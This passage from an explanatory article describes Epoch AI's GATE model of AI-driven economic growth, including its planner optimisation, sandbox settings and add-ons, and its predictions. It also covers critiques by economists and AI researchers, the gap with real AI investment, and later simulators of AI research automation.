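Epoch chose a planner partly to avoid guessing how many AI companies there will be and how they will compete. A planner's problem is also easier to compute. The planner knows the exact training requirement and that AI will eventually do every task. It owns everything, so it needs no outside financing and makes any investment that raises lifetime welfare.

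### How the program finds a solution

The FTM can work forwards, because each step depends only on the one before. GATE has to solve for every year at once, because the best investment in 2025 depends on what chips will be worth in 2040, which depends on all the investments in between. Changing an assumption about the distant future, such as the cost of running AI on the hardest tasks, therefore also changes spending in the first year.

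No formula solves the model's equations, so the program searches for a solution. It divides time into one-year steps and tasks into 20 groups for assigning AI workers, or 100 for assigning people. Each year, the planner splits GWP into five shares and compute into two. Each set must add up to 100%, so the last share in each follows from the others, which leaves five free choices. The sandbox normally shows 80 years, but the program plans for 160, because a planner who saw the world end in year 80 would stop investing well before then.

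That makes 800 numbers to choose. The program chooses them by gradient descent, which is also used to train neural networks. It starts by guessing all 800, simulates the economy, and adds up the planner's welfare. It then calculates whether raising or lowering each number would increase the total, adjusts them all slightly, and repeats until the improvements become negligible or it reaches a set number of rounds.

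A search like this can stop at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best. The paper's appendix still has a bracketed reminder to explain how the program avoids this, but no explanation. Epoch built in two checks. The first solves a simpler problem in which the planner makes a single set of choices for each phase, such as the years before automation rises. If this crude plan beats the detailed one, the search has failed. The second check is for very high consumption, where an extra dollar adds so little welfare that the program has trouble finding which changes improve the plan. Epoch replaces the welfare formula at those levels with one that flattens more slowly, solves again, and tests whether the new plan does better under the original formula.

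Trouble is more likely with a substitution parameter far below zero or very close to it, an η that is large or close to 1, or an extreme FLOP gap. In an earlier version of the documentation, Epoch AI advises users who get a strange result to change the settings slightly and see whether the result changes a lot. If it does, the cause is probably the search and not the economics.

### Spending before AI earns anything

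At the default settings, the planner immediately puts 20% of world output into AI, according to the launch post. *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025), by Potlogea and Ho, who both worked on GATE, puts the share at 24%, or about $25 trillion in 2025. For comparison, the world saves about 27% of its output for all purposes. The launch post says much of the money comes out of ordinary capital and goes into chip factories and data centres.

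Almost none of this spending pays off at first. AI can do only the easiest tenth of tasks, and the starting stock of chips already supplies thousands of times more labour for those tasks than people could. Under the production formula and default settings, even unlimited compute for them would raise world output by only about 0.03%, or about $30 billion a year. The planner is spending hundreds of times that amount.

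The spending is meant to automate the later tasks. Potlogea and Ho point out that the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and that AI able to do all their work would capture much of that value. The following rough estimate assumes that full automation is ten years away and that a year of it is worth what the world's workers earn in a year. Getting there one year sooner is worth about $30 trillion to today's planner if the economy hasn't grown by then, about $22 trillion if output and consumption have doubled, and about $11 trillion if they have grown tenfold. The value falls with growth because, although workers' pay is larger in a richer world, the planner values each dollar less. At those values, spending many trillions a year to speed up automation can be sensible.

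The planner invests early even though chips and algorithms will be better closer to automation. Chips become ruinously expensive if the stock grows too fast, so the planner has to start building early. Research is even harder to speed up. With λ at 0.14, doubling this year's research spending raises the rate of progress by only 10%, so the same money achieves more when spread over many years. Training compute bought early also still counts at the end.

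In GATE, automation starts to rise once a training run reaches 10^28.1 FLOP. The starting stock of chips does 10^28 FLOP a year, so a planner who used every chip for training could reach that threshold in about 14 months without buying any more. The FTM limits the largest run to about 10% of the world's AI compute. GATE has no such cap, and its chips aren't divided among rival companies.

Epoch warns in its FAQ that investment in the first years of a simulation can differ considerably from real-world investment. GATE calculates the best investment path from the first year on for a planner who is certain about where AI is heading, instead of projecting actual investment forward.

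## Settings and predictions of the GATE sandbox

The sandbox is a web page that solves the planner's problem. When a user changes an input, it computes a new plan and redraws graphs of GWP and its growth, consumption, the share of tasks AI can do, the largest training run, and the planner's allocation of money and compute. GATE has more than forty inputs, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). A user can set them one at a time or load a preset, such as one that gives every input its 5th-percentile value. A comparison mode shows saved runs side by side.

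### The most influential settings

Epoch AI's impression from using the model is that the training requirement, the FLOP gap and the two returns to research affect the results most. It plans to do a proper sensitivity analysis. The table adds four other settings that users are likely to want to change.

| Setting | Default | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Training requirement | 10^36.5 effective FLOP | 10^33 to 10^41 |
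| FLOP gap, as a fraction of the distance from the starting run to the requirement | 0.55 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Returns to hardware research | 5.2 | 4.3 to 7.1 |
| Returns to software research | 1.25 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Highest possible software efficiency (2025 = 1) | 10^4 | 100 to 10^12 |
| Substitution parameter ρ | −0.65 | −5 to −0.2 |
| Steepness of the cost of adding chips quickly (χ) | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Discount rate | 5% a year | 3% to 7% |

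The ranges for the returns come from the estimates Epoch relies on and may not match the limits on the sandbox page. Epoch's paper *GATE* differs from the documentation in places. It gives the software limit a range of 50 to 10^8 and, in one passage, a central value of 10^5, and it once puts the gap fraction at 0.52. If a user enters an extreme value and the program can't find a solution, the sandbox usually shows an error.

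The next table shows the effect of the first two settings, with the contribution of runtime compute left at its default. Training run sizes are multiples of the starting run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Training requirement | Gap fraction | Run at which automation starts to rise | Run for full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 0.55 | 6 times | 63,000 times |
| 10^36.5 | 0.4 | 9,600 times | 200 million times |
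| 10^36.5 | 0.55 | 230 times | 200 million times |
| 10^36.5 | 0.8 | Already passed | 200 million times |
| 10^41 | 0.55 | 24,000 times | 6 trillion times |

As in the playground, a small gap makes automation start late and then move quickly. With a fraction of 0.8, the starting run is already past the threshold, and AI can do about 13.5% of tasks from the first year instead of 10%.

The software limit determines how much of the remaining increase can come from better algorithms. A run 200 million times larger requires an increase of 8.3 orders of magnitude (OOMs). Software can supply at most four of these by default, or two if the limit is set to 100. The rest has to come from more chips, better chips and a larger share of chips used for training.

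### The three add-ons

Epoch built three add-ons because the default results looked far too aggressive. They are off unless a user switches them on.

The first is the R&D wedge, which lowers the value that GATE's planner places on research. A company usually keeps only part of the value of its discoveries, because competitors benefit too. The planner owns everything and counts the full value, so without the wedge it would fund more research than a market would. Users can set the wedge from 2 to 20, and the default is 8.

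Epoch AI writes in the documentation that a wedge of 5 cuts research investment "by 1/5th", but the accompanying formula divides investment by 5, which is a cut of four fifths. Progress falls much less than investment because λ is only 0.14. A wedge of 5 leaves 5^(−0.14), or 80%, of the progress, and a wedge of 20 leaves 66%.

The formula, which is supposed to give the gain from one more research dollar, also seems to contain a mistake. With λ below 1, dividing the investment by 5 as printed makes that gain about four times as large, but the add-on is meant to reduce it. A further factor of 1/5 appears to be missing. Including it would reduce the gain to 80% of its original value.

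Epoch gives two accounts of what happens after the planner chooses a plan. According to *GATE*, the program finds the best plan under the pessimistic returns, then runs the economy with that plan and the true returns. Research turns out better than the planner expected, but the planner never revises the plan because solving the problem again every year would take far more computing. According to the documentation, the wedge also lowers the actual returns, so research achieves less even when the planner pays for it, and the add-on slows progress more.

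The second add-on makes the planner uncertain about how far automation can go. The user lists possible ceilings on the share of tasks AI can ever do and gives each a probability. Automation follows the same path under every ceiling until it reaches that ceiling, so the planner can rule out a ceiling only when AI passes it. In the documentation's example, the planner starts with a 50% chance that the ceiling is half of all tasks, a 30% chance that it is 80%, and a 20% chance that AI can do every task.

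| Stage | Ceiling at 50% | Ceiling at 80% | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| AI passes 50% of tasks (documentation) | 0% | 55% | 45% |
| AI passes 50% of tasks (rule in the paper) | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| AI passes 80% of tasks | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In the documentation, the planner splits the discarded 50% equally, so each remaining possibility gains 25 points. The paper uses the ordinary rule for conditional probability, which scales up the remaining chances in proportion, from 30% to 60% and from 20% to 40%. The paper's rule is sounder here because AI would pass 50% under both remaining possibilities, so passing it is no reason to change their relative odds. The equal split makes the planner a little too optimistic.

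In this add-on, GATE always treats the highest ceiling on the list as the true one, so in the example AI does end up able to do every task. A user who wants AI to stall at 80% has to make that the highest ceiling, and then the planner gives no chance to a higher one. The add-on therefore cannot simulate investors who bet on full automation and lose.

The third add-on stops workers from moving between tasks. Every task starts with the same number of people, and that number changes only with population growth. By default, people whose tasks AI takes over move to other tasks at once. GATE has no option for slower movement, because workers would then have to weigh a new task's current wage against how soon AI will take it over.

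The table shows how much world output would rise at the default settings if AI supplied unlimited labour for some tasks while capital stayed the same.

| Share of tasks AI does | Output if people move | Output if people stay |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 3.1 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 45 times | 10 times |

### What the default run predicts

With the default settings, world output grows by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho, who report this figure, think it extremely unlikely to come true. Growth exceeds 20% a year by the time AI can do 30% of tasks, and becomes explosive, passing 30% a year, when AI can do between 50% and 70% of them. AI may actually do fewer tasks than these percentages, which measure what it is able to do.

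The launch post for *GATE* describes the same pattern less precisely. During automation, growth is 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year, or roughly 6% to 60%, and the gains arrive over about a decade. Even with modest returns to research, the world builds enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. AI investment in the first year is again $20 trillion to $25 trillion. Spending on chips, chip factories and data centres may exceed 10% of GWP.

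Growth gets this high because AI keeps taking over more tasks. Suppose that AI labour is plentiful on every task AI can do, that people move freely to the rest, and that capital stays the same. At the default settings, output then grows at about

1.65 × (yearly rise in the share of tasks AI can do) / (share of tasks left to people)

If the share of tasks AI can do rises by nine percentage points a year, the formula gives growth of 21% when AI can do 30% of tasks, 30% when it can do half and 50% when it can do 70%. These rates are close to those in the full simulation, although the formula leaves out the new capital that a richer economy builds. That pace of automation requires training compute to grow about fourfold (0.6 OOMs) a year. The effective compute of the largest training runs grew about tenfold a year in the decade before 2023, so the default run produces extraordinary economic growth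 without unusually fast technical progress.

### The run with every add-on

Potlogea and Ho also ran GATE with all three add-ons at once. They set the wedge to 10, kept workers in their original tasks, and had the planner give equal odds to automation stopping at 30% and to full automation. When AI could do 40% of tasks, the economy grew by 12% a year, about as fast as East Asian economies at their 20th-century peaks. Growth still became explosive around full automation.

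By the time AI can do 40% of tasks in this run, it has passed the 30% ceiling, so the planner knows that full automation is possible. Uncertainty can therefore affect the 12% figure only through the investment the planner held back earlier. Keeping workers in place affects it more directly, by reducing the 1.65 in the formula to 1. If AI gains seven percentage points of tasks a year at that stage, output grows by about 12% a year when workers stay and 19% when they move.

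The add-ons have less effect on the planner's spending. The wedge alone barely changes investment in 2025. One likely reason is that, at a wedge of 10, the planner still expects a given research budget to bring 72% of the progress it would without the wedge. The wedge also does not change the cost or value of chips. Adding uncertainty about the 30% ceiling has a larger effect, and together the two add-ons lower first-year AI investment from 24% of GWP to about 15%, which is still about $16 trillion.

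Potlogea and Ho don't explain why the planner keeps spending so much, but GATE's equations suggest it is because even the pessimistic case is very valuable. If AI went from doing 10% of tasks to 30% and never got any further, world output would still rise by about half with the same capital, once there was plenty of AI labour for those tasks. At the size of today's economy, that is more than $50 trillion a year. Most of the early spending goes towards reaching 30%, so it pays off even if automation stops there.

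The planner also has to invest before it knows whether it will get full automation, which has a 50% chance. It learns the answer only when AI can do more than 30% of tasks. The training run for full automation is about 40,000 times larger than the one that reaches 30%, and expanding the stock of chips quickly is so expensive that a planner who waited would fall years behind. The 15% figure depends on these odds, though, and a planner who thought full automation very unlikely would presumably spend less.

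### Epoch's reading of the results

Epoch AI treats these figures as qualitative in the launch post for *GATE*, and warns in the documentation that some results may come from errors in the search for a solution. According to Epoch, the add-ons can make the simulation especially unstable, so runs with the most realistic frictions need the most checking.

Epoch warns in the documentation that GATE's predictions are probably poor near full automation and afterwards. Once AI can do every task, the planner stops training, because the main purpose of training in GATE is to increase the number of tasks AI can do. In reality, further training might still be worthwhile, because better AI might do valuable work that no person can do.

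Despite the warnings, Potlogea and Ho draw two conclusions. The first is that Baumol effects, which sceptics often cite as the reason AI can't cause explosive growth, are weaker than they had expected. Large accelerations came well before full automation, and setting ρ further below zero usually didn't prevent them.

This conclusion depends on automation continuing as well as on the value of ρ. The tasks left to people limit output at any given level of automation, but the limit rises each time AI learns to do another group of tasks. If automation stopped at 30%, the economy would get one large gain and then slow down. This can't happen under GATE's default map, because more training compute keeps adding tasks until AI can do everything. The simulations show that scarce human work need not hold growth back much while automation continues, but not that automation will continue.

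Potlogea and Ho's second conclusion is that the world may be investing too little in AI. They are less confident in this one because real spending is far below the planner's and they can't tell why. Companies may expect regulation or heavy taxes on their profits, and nobody knows what it will cost to automate physical work. Investors might also be copying each other, or they might see something that GATE gets wrong. Potlogea and Ho add that any case for more investment has to be weighed against the harm AI development could do to others.

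GATE's developers recommend optimism with only moderate confidence. They think it's a mistake to assign a probability below 1% or above 99% to growth exceeding 30% a year by the end of the century, which rules out only the most confident views on either side. They left the add-ons off by default because the more bottlenecks they added to make the results less extreme, the more they would have been choosing the answer themselves.

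In January 2026, Epoch AI (2026) wrote that GATE shows how AI could bring explosive growth, with over a fifth of yearly output reinvested in AI "even under conditions of uncertainty". Potlogea and Ho's run with uncertainty gave a lower figure of 15%, so the two figures probably come from different settings. Epoch also wrote that making the model's predictions realistic would take further work to fit it to real-world data and adjust its equations.

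### What stays fixed

Every run has a single planner, and no setting adds rival companies that race each other, withhold a model or use their market power to charge high prices. GATE also has no wages, prices or interest rates, so a user can't see whether workers end up better or worse off. *GATE* says this also makes the model harder to test. Interest rates, for example, reflect what investors expect, so they could show that a prediction was wrong years before the growth figures did.

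AI workers in GATE need only compute. A plumbing task becomes automatable when the training run is large enough, and nobody has to design, build or pay for robots. A user can raise the runtime cost of the hardest tasks, but this only makes them more expensive to run and doesn't capture limits on how fast robot factories can expand. Training data isn't an input either.

GATE's set of tasks is fixed. New kinds of work appeared after earlier waves of automation, and some economists expect the same with AI, but GATE can't model this. Economic incentives can affect when AI automates tasks, but not in what order. GATE also has no setting for a law that reserves judging or legal work for people. The closest substitute is to cap the share of tasks AI can automate slightly below 100%, but the planner would then know about the cap from the start.

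In GATE, as in the playground, innovation happens only in AI chips and AI software. GATE also can't produce a software intelligence explosion, at least as people usually describe it. Software efficiency could rise by several orders of magnitude within a year, but according to Potlogea and Ho, the whole economy would have to grow by about 1,000% a year at the same time.

In *GATE*, Epoch suggests using the model to study policies such as a cap on large training runs or a tax on AI hardware, but its tables of settings include neither. A user could approximate a hardware tax by raising the adjustment costs of adding chips, though these mostly penalise fast expansion, whereas a tax would apply to every chip.

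### Whether the sandbox still runs

The sandbox was working in February 2026. For an Epoch AI article on automating its own staff's work, a staff member asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build a copy from the paper, the original web page, descriptions of the graphs and the ranges of the settings. The resulting website functioned but lacked the comparison mode, and many of its predictions were far from those of what the article calls the "existing live version". GWP, for example, changed much less. The author thought AI had a 10% chance of matching the original by the end of 2026, mainly because it is difficult to get the numerical search to work reliably. For the same reason, someone with only the published equations would struggle to check the sandbox's results independently.

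Copies of the sandbox's page from later in 2026 contain the documentation but no controls or graphs. Epoch may have removed the tool, or the copies may have lost the page's interactive parts, as often happens. The documentation still describes settings that users can change, so it is unclear whether the sandbox has run since February. Epoch's plans for 2026 include a new interactive model of trends in AI revenue and compute, but no new version of GATE.

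## Economists' and AI researchers' objections to GATE

Economists thought GATE turned AI progress into economic growth far too quickly, while a researcher who forecasts AI progress thought it left out the most capable AI systems. Epoch AI published a review from each perspective.

### Golub's review

In a review that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub recommended GATE for publication and said he could imagine it in a leading economics journal. He liked that physical limits and scarce human labor hold AI back in the model, and he contrasted this with how technology leaders talk about AI.

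Golub disagreed outright only with Epoch's description of AI workers as "accumulable" labour, which an economy can build up like machines. He replied that companies switch copies of an AI on and off as needed, while algorithms, software and specialised equipment accumulate. The dispute is mostly about wording, because GATE's equations already work roughly as he describes. Chips and software efficiency carry over from one year to the next, and the number of AI workers depends on how many that year's compute can run.

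Golub's objection to the substitution parameter ρ matters more for the results. An AI that takes over routine work can make experienced staff more valuable, and a later AI might supervise or replace them. Human work could therefore be a severe bottleneck at one stage and a mild one at another, but GATE uses a single ρ for all tasks and all years. If AI supplies unlimited labour for half of all tasks while people move to the other half and capital stays the same, output rises 1.7-fold at a ρ of −5, 3.1-fold at the default of −0.65, and about 15-fold at −0.2. Users can try different values but can't make ρ change during a run.

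Golub also questioned how GATE treats runtime compute. In the model, a larger training run lets an AI do a difficult task with less runtime compute, but developers generally charge the most per token (a short piece of text) for their largest models. Both can be true if a larger model solves a problem in far fewer tokens, and Golub wanted Epoch to explain this.

Golub thought taxes and subsidies would be easy to add and useful for policy. A government might subsidise tools that make workers more productive instead of AI that replaces them, and a race for a monopoly might push companies to spend too much on research. AI research can also cause harm that developers don't bear, such as loss of control over weapons, biological hazards or political instability. He therefore doubted that the world obviously does too little of it. The sandbox's R&D wedge runs only from 2 to 20, so users can only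 model research as worth more to society than to those who fund it. Modelling the opposite would require a wedge below 1.

### Greenblatt's review

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote the other review that Epoch AI published. He spent about three hours on it, skimmed parts of the paper, and was unsure about several of his criticisms. He thought GATE was better than earlier models at showing how companies earn money from automation and invest it in chip factories. But he thought it made fatal assumptions about takeoff that in effect ignored AI with superhuman speed or quality.

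Greenblatt couldn't tell how GATE handled diminishing returns to software research near the limits of efficiency. The equations do cover this, since progress slows as efficiency approaches its ceiling. He also asked how AI becomes a better researcher with more training, but research in GATE depends only on money, and by default a tenfold budget speeds up progress by just 38%. He asked whether AI could build chip factories faster or bypass the chip industry with something like nanotechnology, but GATE's two-year timescale for expanding chip production stays the same however capable AI becomes.

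GATE also divides compute only between training AI and running it. Greenblatt believed that developers used more compute for research experiments than for either. Davidson's model does include compute for experiments as an input to software research.

Greenblatt found the website's 95th-percentile scenario much less aggressive than his own median forecast. He suspected that no settings would reproduce his view, but he couldn't be sure. Simulations ran slowly, with no clear sign that they were running, and one never finished.

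### Two economists on 23% growth

Soon after GATE came out, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discussed it on their podcast, *Justified Posteriors*, in the episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. Benzell had commented on an earlier version of the model, and Epoch hadn't adopted all his suggestions. Before the discussion, both hosts put the probability of the growth that GATE predicts for 2027 at about one in a thousand. Afterwards, Fradkin raised his estimate very slightly. Benzell kept his, but said that thinking the scenario through had made him a little more sceptical.

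Benzell imagined that AI able to do every non-physical task arrived the next day. He guessed that it could do about 25% of the world's work without new physical equipment, so companies would have to automate nearly all of that by 2027 to get close to 20% growth. Under GATE's equations, plentiful AI labour for a quarter of tasks would raise output by 33% if workers stayed on their current tasks and by 61% if they moved to others. Benzell's scenario is therefore consistent with GATE on the size of the gain, and most of the disagreement is about speed. Fradkin added that firms often spend years reorganising around a new technology before it raises output.

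They rejected several of GATE's assumptions:

- **One ρ for every pair of tasks.** Washing a customer's hair and cutting it go together, but a podcast is fine without a transcript. Benzell advised users to set ρ well below zero, because the few tasks that nothing can replace will hold back the rest.
- **The link between compute and automation.** They thought Epoch had simply made up the shape of the curve. When Fradkin reduced the FLOP gap fraction from 0.55 to 0.4, the surge in growth moved from 2027 to 2028.
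- **A planner who decides how much to save.** Benzell wanted users to set the saving rate themselves. Full automation would move income from workers to owners of capital, who may save a different share of it, and governments can also change national saving by running deficits.
- **Interchangeable capital.** Automating physical work would require replacing much of today's equipment with robots, which could take as long as electrifying the world's cars.

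Benzell set the training requirement to 10^41 FLOP, the highest the site accepted, and still got 10% growth in 2030. He thought a scenario tool should allow scenarios without a takeoff. The sandbox's closest option is a low ceiling on automation in the uncertainty add-on.

Fradkin accepted that 10^41 FLOP would be enough compute for full automation, but not that it would guarantee automation, since researchers might not have found the right algorithms. Epoch also warns in *GATE* that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training runs somewhere between 10^28 and 10^31 FLOP. GATE's default training requirement is 10^36.5 effective FLOP. Even if software reaches its maximum 10,000-fold improvement, meeting that requirement through training alone would take about 10^32.5 physical FLOP, which is above that range.

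Benzell also objected that only one organisation trains AI in GATE. If five laboratories each train their own model, he would divide the training compute by five, which he guessed might delay automation by only a year. At the default run's fourfold yearly growth, making up that fivefold reduction would take about 14 months. The compute may need to be divided by more than five, because according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, and not all of it for training.

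Some of their objections imply that GATE is too pessimistic. AI can improve work that machines already do, for example by choosing when to heat a warehouse, but in GATE it never makes existing equipment more productive.

GATE also simplifies demand. It has a single consumer good, and Epoch concedes that this leaves out how people's spending changes as they get richer. The CES function does make automated work cheaper and shrink that work's share of the economy, but GATE doesn't model people having enough of a particular good. People who already have enough to eat, for example, won't buy ten times more food because AI has made it cheap.

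Benzell was at first 90% confident that a model like this would help with scenario planning. He came to think GATE is poor at prediction and not yet a practical planning tool, though he gave no new percentage. Both hosts valued it as a way for technologists and economists to argue about the same numbers.

### Why investors don't spend like the planner

GATE's investment figure for 2025 can already be compared with actual spending, unlike its growth figure for 2027. The model's planner spends about $25 trillion on AI in 2025. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) added up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which account for most spending on AI infrastructure.

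| Year | Capital spending of the five firms | Relative to US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

These totals include some warehouses and offices, and the firms spend part of the money outside the United States. Epoch AI's narrower measure, which covers only computing infrastructure within the US economy, was 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026. AI investment is growing very fast on either measure but remains far below the planner's. The 2025 total in the table is about 0.4% of world output, and the planner spends about 65 times as much. If the firms' spending kept doubling every year after 2026, it would reach $25 trillion in about 2031.

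Much of this gap comes from GATE's steep adjustment costs. Under the default settings, $209 billion buys new chips equal to 130% of the starting stock that GATE uses for running AI, and $10 trillion buys 420%. The planner therefore pays 48 times as much for about three times as many chips. If χ, which controls how steeply costs rise, were 3 instead of 4, the larger order would cost $1.4 trillion. The dollar figure depends heavily on this input, which Epoch set by judgement, though a planner facing lower costs would also buy more chips.

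Growth hasn't taken off either. US output rose by 2.2% over the year to the fourth quarter of 2025, and AI investment accounted for about a fifth of that growth, according to Wachter and Wachter. Edwards (2026) reported a calculation by the research firm Pantheon Macroeconomics that business spending on equipment would have shrunk without AI spending. Building data centres adds to GDP whether or not the AI inside them automates anything, so these figures are weak evidence about how much AI has automated. World growth would have to rise almost eightfold from its recent average of 3% to match GATE's forecast for 2027.

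Golub's review helps explain why investors don't behave like GATE's planner. He pointed out that, apart from research spillovers, the planner's choices match those of a market in which people can trade and insure against everything that matters. So if GATE's account of AI is correct, profit-seeking investors who accept it should spend enormous sums, unless something keeps them from collecting the returns.

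If rivals can copy each discovery, a developer has less reason to pay for it, and there would be a case for public subsidies. Potlogea and Ho found that GATE's R&D wedge, which models this effect, barely changed investment in 2025. But their test probably understates the problem, because the wedge applies only to research. Competitors can also imitate an expensive trained model, and GATE counts training as ordinary use of chips. Fradkin guessed that the difficulty of capturing the gains outweighs any overspending from a race.

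Investors who accept GATE's account of the technology might also invest little because they expect governments to restrict AI or tax away unusually high profits. Low investment would then be a mistake only if those policies were misguided. Policies that prevent the harms Golub describes might be worth the lost growth.

Investors may also doubt that full automation is coming. With both the wedge and investor uncertainty switched on, GATE's planner still spends about 15% of world output, but it initially assumes a 50% chance that AI will eventually do every task. Real investors may think the chance is much lower, or that full automation will take far longer. In that case the spending gap reflects different beliefs, and it is evidence that the world invests too little only if GATE's assumptions are more accurate than investors' beliefs. Potlogea and Ho also mention psychological reasons, such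 as a dislike of unknown odds or a habit of expecting things to stay normal, which would mean that investors are making a mistake.

Wachter and Wachter work in the opposite direction, inferring what firms expect from how much they invest. In their model, a firm adds capital until the last dollar earns just enough to cover depreciation and the return that investors require. The best amount of capital is then proportional to productivity, so a jump in investment shows how much more productive the firm expects to be. They find that spending planned through 2027 makes sense if productivity in the AI sector rises about 2.7-fold. That alone would add about 5 percentage points to cumulative US output growth by 2030. With further jumps in productivity, the additional growth could reach 58 points according to the abstract, or about 40 according to the introduction.

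Even the low figure is several times what some economists expect from AI, but it is far below GATE's 23% in a single year. The method assumes investors are right, so it can't show whether they are. It overestimates growth if companies are overspending in a race, and underestimates it if they can collect only a small part of AI's value.

*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) suggests that developers may already be scaling up faster than would maximise their profits. Training compute is growing about fivefold a year. Under most assumptions about demand, that exceeds the profit-maximising rate given recent improvements in chips and algorithms. The two rates match only if customers' willingness to pay for better models barely levels off as quality rises. This doesn't directly contradict GATE, because a developer earns only what customers pay, while GATE's planner counts the benefits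 to everyone. But it does mean that a profit-seeking company has little reason to scale up as fast as the planner would.

The last possibility is that GATE is wrong in a way that investors can see. It may, for instance, underestimate how long physical automation takes or overstate how reliably more compute automates more tasks. If so, its growth forecasts are wrong too, since the early spending and the early growth come from the same assumptions. Potlogea and Ho read the gap as a sign that the world invests too little, but a wrong model could also produce a large gap.

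### Criticism from both sides

Potlogea and Ho argued for taking GATE's results seriously, partly because its critics disagree about whether it predicts too much growth or too little. Sceptics note that it leaves out robots, market power and the time new technology takes to spread. Some AI researchers find it far too conservative because it doesn't allow a software intelligence explosion or let AI speed up technology in general. Potlogea and Ho conclude that people who are nearly certain that explosive growth will or won't happen are probably overconfident.

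The argument does show that a list of omissions can't settle whether GATE's growth figures are too high or too low. Pointing out that GATE has no robots doesn't show that the figures are too high, because it also leaves out any help AI might give to medicine or farming. But the errors may not cancel. If adding robots would cut growth by 15 percentage points and adding new inventions would raise it by 2, GATE would be far too optimistic even though it had critics on both sides.

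The critics also object to different things. Greenblatt's complaint is mainly about how fast AI could improve once it is better than people at research. Benzell and Fradkin doubt that GDP would respond as quickly as GATE predicts, though they think there is a high chance that scaling alone will produce very powerful AI. Both objections could be right, because AI could improve faster than GATE allows while GDP grows more slowly than it predicts.

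Benzell's one-in-a-thousand probability for 2027 is also compatible with Epoch's advice against extreme confidence, because that advice concerns explosive growth at any time this century. Someone could accept both and still consider GATE's default run a poor guide to the next few years. The case for moderate confidence rests mainly on how little anyone knows about full automation, and that would be just as true without GATE.

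AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares forecasts, including Epoch's, in which AI adds between 0.1% and 30% to yearly growth. In May 2026, it judged the sceptics to be ahead so far, but noted that forecasts of explosive growth are mostly about later years. It suggests watching whether wage gaps between occupations narrow, whether AI spreads into regulated industries such as health care, and whether scientific output starts to grow with compute instead of the number of researchers. AI Frontiers groups Epoch with economists who expect AI to automate innovation in general, but growth in GATE comes from adding AI workers and capital, so the last test would be of little use in assessing GATE.

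### Later research

In *GATE*, Epoch invited other researchers to test the model, for example by adjusting its inputs to match current spending on compute. That would show which assumptions have to change for the planner to spend only 0.4% of world output in 2025, and whether growth still becomes explosive with those changes. No one appears to have published such a test. In its launch post, Epoch also promised a technical paper on the model's predictions, but the fullest account it seems to have published is Potlogea and Ho's essay.

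Later work has tended to cite GATE without running it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists GATE in its references, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes it as a predecessor.

DICE-AI, the planner model in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026), gives a different pattern of investment from GATE. Its AI both automates tasks and speeds up innovation across the economy, and GATE leaves out the second effect. If AI only sped up innovation, the best share of output to invest in it would start high and fall as ideas got harder to find. If AI only automated tasks, that share would generally rise, because the benefits of automation arrive gradually. With both effects, the share falls at first and rises later. GATE's planner puts a fifth of world output into AI at once for automation alone. DICE-AI's planner does not invest so heavily at the start when AI only automates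 tasks, so GATE's large early investment probably comes from its particular assumptions about training compute and chip costs.

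## Simulators of AI research automation, 2025–2026

Greenblatt's main complaint about GATE was that it couldn't represent AI that is much better than people at AI research. Two other groups have built simulations around that kind of AI. Both simulations estimate how fast AI software improves once AI does much of the work of improving it, and leave out GWP, jobs and most of the economy.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) start from the day a developer deploys AI that can do AI research by itself. The paper, published by the research organisation Forethought, gives the program as pseudocode. It has four main inputs:

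- how much the new AI speeds up software progress at first
- the returns to software research
- how far software is from its limits
- how quickly extra researchers working in parallel stop helping

The number of chips stays fixed, so the research equation implies that each doubling of research speed takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, where r is the return to software research. This is 87% as long with the FTM's default r of 1.25, and 119% as long with an r of 0.8.

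*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* illustrates the scale of a large explosion with an estimate from Greenblatt. A millionfold gain in efficiency might turn 30,000 AI researchers thinking at 30 times human speed into 30 million far more capable ones thinking at 120 times human speed. Davidson and Houlden call their model "extremely basic" and don't put much faith in its specific numbers. A LessWrong commenter thought they should have stressed this more, because a 40-page paper with a Monte Carlo simulation makes crude guesses look firmer than they are.

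The AI Futures Project released a much more detailed simulator, the AI Futures Model, on 31 December 2025. It runs at aifuturesmodel.com, alongside an interactive diagram, an explanation of the equations and its authors' forecasts. The authors include Kokotajlo, whose 2023 playground run showed runaway growth in 2028, and Eli Lifland, who had worked with him on *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly automates its own development.

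### From task length to an automated coder

The simulation first estimates the arrival date of an Automated Coder (AC), an AI system that could replace a developer's entire coding staff. Like the FTM, the model assumes that an AC requires a certain amount of effective compute, but it estimates that amount from a benchmark instead of the brain.

The benchmark is METR's time horizon. METR gives AI systems software tasks and records how long skilled people need for each one. A system's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time. The horizon has grown roughly exponentially with release date, which makes the trend easy to extrapolate.

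The program converts this line from dates into effective compute. It estimates how fast effective compute would have grown if people had done all the research, and from that how much effective compute it took to double the horizon. Then it extends the trend to the horizon the user thinks an AC would need. In December, Kokotajlo estimated that horizon at 3 years of human work and Lifland at roughly 125 years.

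A separate setting determines whether each doubling of the horizon needs as much additional effective compute as the last. As a made-up example, suppose the horizon is now one hour, the next doubling takes a third of an OOM of effective compute, and a working year has 2,000 hours. The table shows how many OOMs are left before AI reaches the AC requirement.

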